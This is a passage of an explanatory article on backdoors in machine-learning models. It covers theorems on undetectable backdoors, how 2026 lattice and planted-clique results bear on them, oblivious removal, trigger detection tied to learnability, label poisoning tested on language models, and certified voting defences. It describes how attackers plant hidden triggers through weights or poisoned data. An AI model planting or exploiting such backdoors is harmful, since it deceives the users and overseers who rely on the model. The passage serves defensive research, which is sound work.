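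The proof does not apply to ResNet-18. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, it requires weights from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. Other researchers have extended the result to arbitrary networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. This technique is still far too slow for practical use.

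Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result for deep networks that holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power. It has three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

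Most image networks train their first layer, so they fail the first condition. The backdoor also differs from the white square in that it lets the attacker change an input greatly with little change in the output, whereas the square makes the network classify a cat as an airplane.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 cosine construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor produces. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the attacker no special power over that network.

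A customer who hires a contractor only for computing power could demand a cryptographic proof that training followed the agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the customer must supply them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the contractor to design the procedure.

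### Do the cryptographic results of 2026 change this?

These theorems would lose their support if someone found an efficient way to solve the problems they rely on. For the cosine network, this means finding short distances between points in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties that make encryption faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm exploits this structure and helps only at sizes far larger than those in use.

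The backdoor theorem relies on unstructured lattices. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream systems that use them. The group also mentions slightly faster classical attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Those attacks also apply to structured lattices but are still too slow to count as efficient.

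The ReLU network depends on the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph of n points. No efficient algorithm is known when the group is much smaller than √n, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026). *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) proposed an encryption scheme that depends on the problem being hard.

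On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the affected systems. The signature theorem doesn't depend on a particular signature scheme, so an attacker can choose one that is still secure. But the attacker can't change the scheme in a model that has already been released, and if that scheme is weak, other people might be able to forge triggers for the backdoor.

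None of this overturns the 2022 theorems. Their narrow conditions limit them far more than the new cryptographic results do.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing one to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their method builds on an old way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random digit, say 8, and asks three other questions:

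1. 3 + 8 = 1
2. 4 − 8 = 6
3. 1 + 6 = 7

The random digit cancels out, leaving the right answer. Corrupting the program's answer to 3 + 4 gains an attacker little, because the program receives that question only if the random digit is 0 or 4. Each of the three questions has about a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the result is right more than half the time. Repeating the process with new random digits and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, especially with a larger modulus.

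A similar approach works on a machine-learning model if its task has enough mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this when the true labels are close to one of three types of function:

| True labels are close to | What the defender gets |
|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function, such as one that depends on only a few inputs or a shallow decision tree | A complete clean model |
| A linear function | A safe answer for each input |
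| A polynomial function | A safe answer for each input |

The defender only queries the suspect model and assumes nothing about how the attacker built it. The final answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but some inputs may still get the wrong label.

The defender must know something about the task, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has shown that the rule linking a photograph's pixels to "cat" or "airplane" is close to any of these functions, so the theorems don't guarantee a defence for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

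The 2022 paper proposes a more familiar way to remove a backdoor without finding it. The defender adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. This stops small changes from having a large effect, but the noise must be larger than the trigger. Noise large enough to hide a white square could also hide the object in the picture. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. An attacker who controls the model can also corrupt its answers for every image near a chosen target, which makes the average wrong.

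### The link between defence and learning

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives. They set up a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function from a known class.
2. Chance draws one input from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
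4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can reach is the larger of 1/2 and

1 − (a constant) × (VC dimension) × ε

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

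The defender detects backdoored inputs by training new models on small random samples, using the suspect model's outputs as labels. A small sample is unlikely to include any of the rare inputs for which the attacker changed the output, so the new models learn the clean function. If most of their outputs for an incoming input differ from the suspect model's, the defender flags that input.

This guarantee is weak for large networks. If the VC dimension of ResNet-18 were about the same as its number of weights, 11 million, the guarantee would hold only for backdoors that affect far fewer than one in 11 million ordinary inputs. A white square in exactly the right place might be that rare.

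The assumption that the trigger is chosen at random is a more serious obstacle. Christiano and colleagues explain that defence becomes impossible if the attacker can choose the trigger, and real attackers usually choose it. A photograph with a trigger stamped on it is also not typical of a collection of ordinary photographs.

A defender with limited time needs an efficient defence, and one exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. Some classes that are hard to learn also have efficient defences. But the class of all reasonably small logic circuits has no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist.

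Decision trees show how defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions to reach an answer. Suppose the clean tree has 1,000 endings and the inputs are random bits. An ending 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so at most 0.1% of inputs need 20 or more questions. If a backdoor changes at most one input in 2⁴⁰, the trigger's path must be at least 20 questions long in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to have a path that long in the clean tree, so the defender can flag any input whose path is 20 questions or longer.

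### What an attacker can hide through poisoned labels

An attacker who controls only the training data can't hide a trigger the way the signature construction does. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, it would teach a defender's model too, so the attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

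Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all the positions, both sides did no better than guessing.

The theorem requires the defender to have as many labelled examples, both triggered and ordinary, as the attacker used. A defender with 2,500 clean photographs has no triggered ones, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or optimise the training images to suit a secret key.

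### Guarantees by voting

Certified defences limit how much any poisoned example can affect the result, so the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. The leading method, Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2021), divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, and 560 label an image "cat", 359 "airplane" and 81 something else. The lead is 201 votes. One poisoned example is in only one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches from "cat" to "airplane", which cuts the lead by two. After 100 poisoned examples, "cat" still leads by one vote, but 101 could change the result. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, give the general rule:

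safe number of changes = (lead − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. This assumes that changing an example can't move it, or any other example, to a different part.

The defender can apply the rule without knowing whether the data is poisoned. If 100 changes can't overturn the observed vote, then undoing 100 changes can't either, so clean data would have given the same answer. This holds for any trigger in the image, whatever its size. The guarantee is only that the poison didn't affect the answer, which could still be wrong for other reasons, such as a tennis ball that fools all 1,000 models without any poison.

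The guarantee covers very little poison in practice. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of CIFAR-10's test images against only nine inserted training images, or 0.018% of the training set. The attacker in the CIFAR-10 example alters 500 training images. Even a unanimous vote among 1,000 models would withstand that many only if a tie went to the right class.

Splitting the training set into more parts means more models voting, but each model has less data to learn from. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on 50 images, or about five per class. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a model needs for good accuracy appear in only a few training examples, so most of the models would have no examples of them.

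Certificates are much stronger when the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 changed labels, because every model could learn from all the images and only the labels were split among the models. These certificates don't cover the white-square attack, which changes the images as well.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues strengthen the label-only guarantee by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. If ten models vote 8 to 2, the ordinary rule covers at most three changed labels. But if changing any one model's vote takes at least 40 changed labels, an attacker needs at least 120 to force a tie. On CIFAR-10, their method with ten parts withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels for the median test image than the ordinary rule did with 1,000 parts.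 The main calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation that allows exact answers.

Voting mainly adds computation and storage after training. If each of the 1,000 models makes the usual number of passes through its own small part of the training data, together they process no more images than one ordinary model would. But every new image must go through all 1,000 networks, and with ResNet-18 the owner would also have to store 11 billion weights.

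Another kind of certificate uses randomness instead of fixed parts. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train models on random samples of the data, add noise to the images and labels, and average the predictions. The defender sets limits on how many examples the attacker changes and how far each training image, label and test image moves. If the average prediction is decisive enough, no attack within those limits can change it. Their framework is the first to certify this mix of random samples and noise against attackers who can move each poisoned image by a limited distance. A trigger that changes the test image a lot requires a larger limit on that image, and therefore more noise.

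Both kinds of certificate require control of training, so they can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

### Detectors and segmentation models

There appear to be no published certificates against poisoning for object detection or semantic segmentation. Rose and Oprea define their guarantee for classification, and the voting rule likewise assumes that each model gives one label.

Voting should extend to segmentation in principle, because each pixel gets one label. If 1,000 segmentation models voted on every pixel, 100 poisoned photographs could affect at most 100 models, so all pixels with a lead of at least 201 votes would be safe simultaneously. But Cityscapes has only about 3,000 training photographs, so each model would have about three to train on.

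Voting is harder to apply to object detectors because they don't produce a fixed set of answers. One model may draw a single box around two cars while another draws two boxes, and the defender would need a rule for deciding which boxes refer to the same object. The models could instead vote on fixed questions, such as whether a car overlaps a particular square of the image. Such a vote could certify that a car is present, but not where its edges are or how many cars there are.
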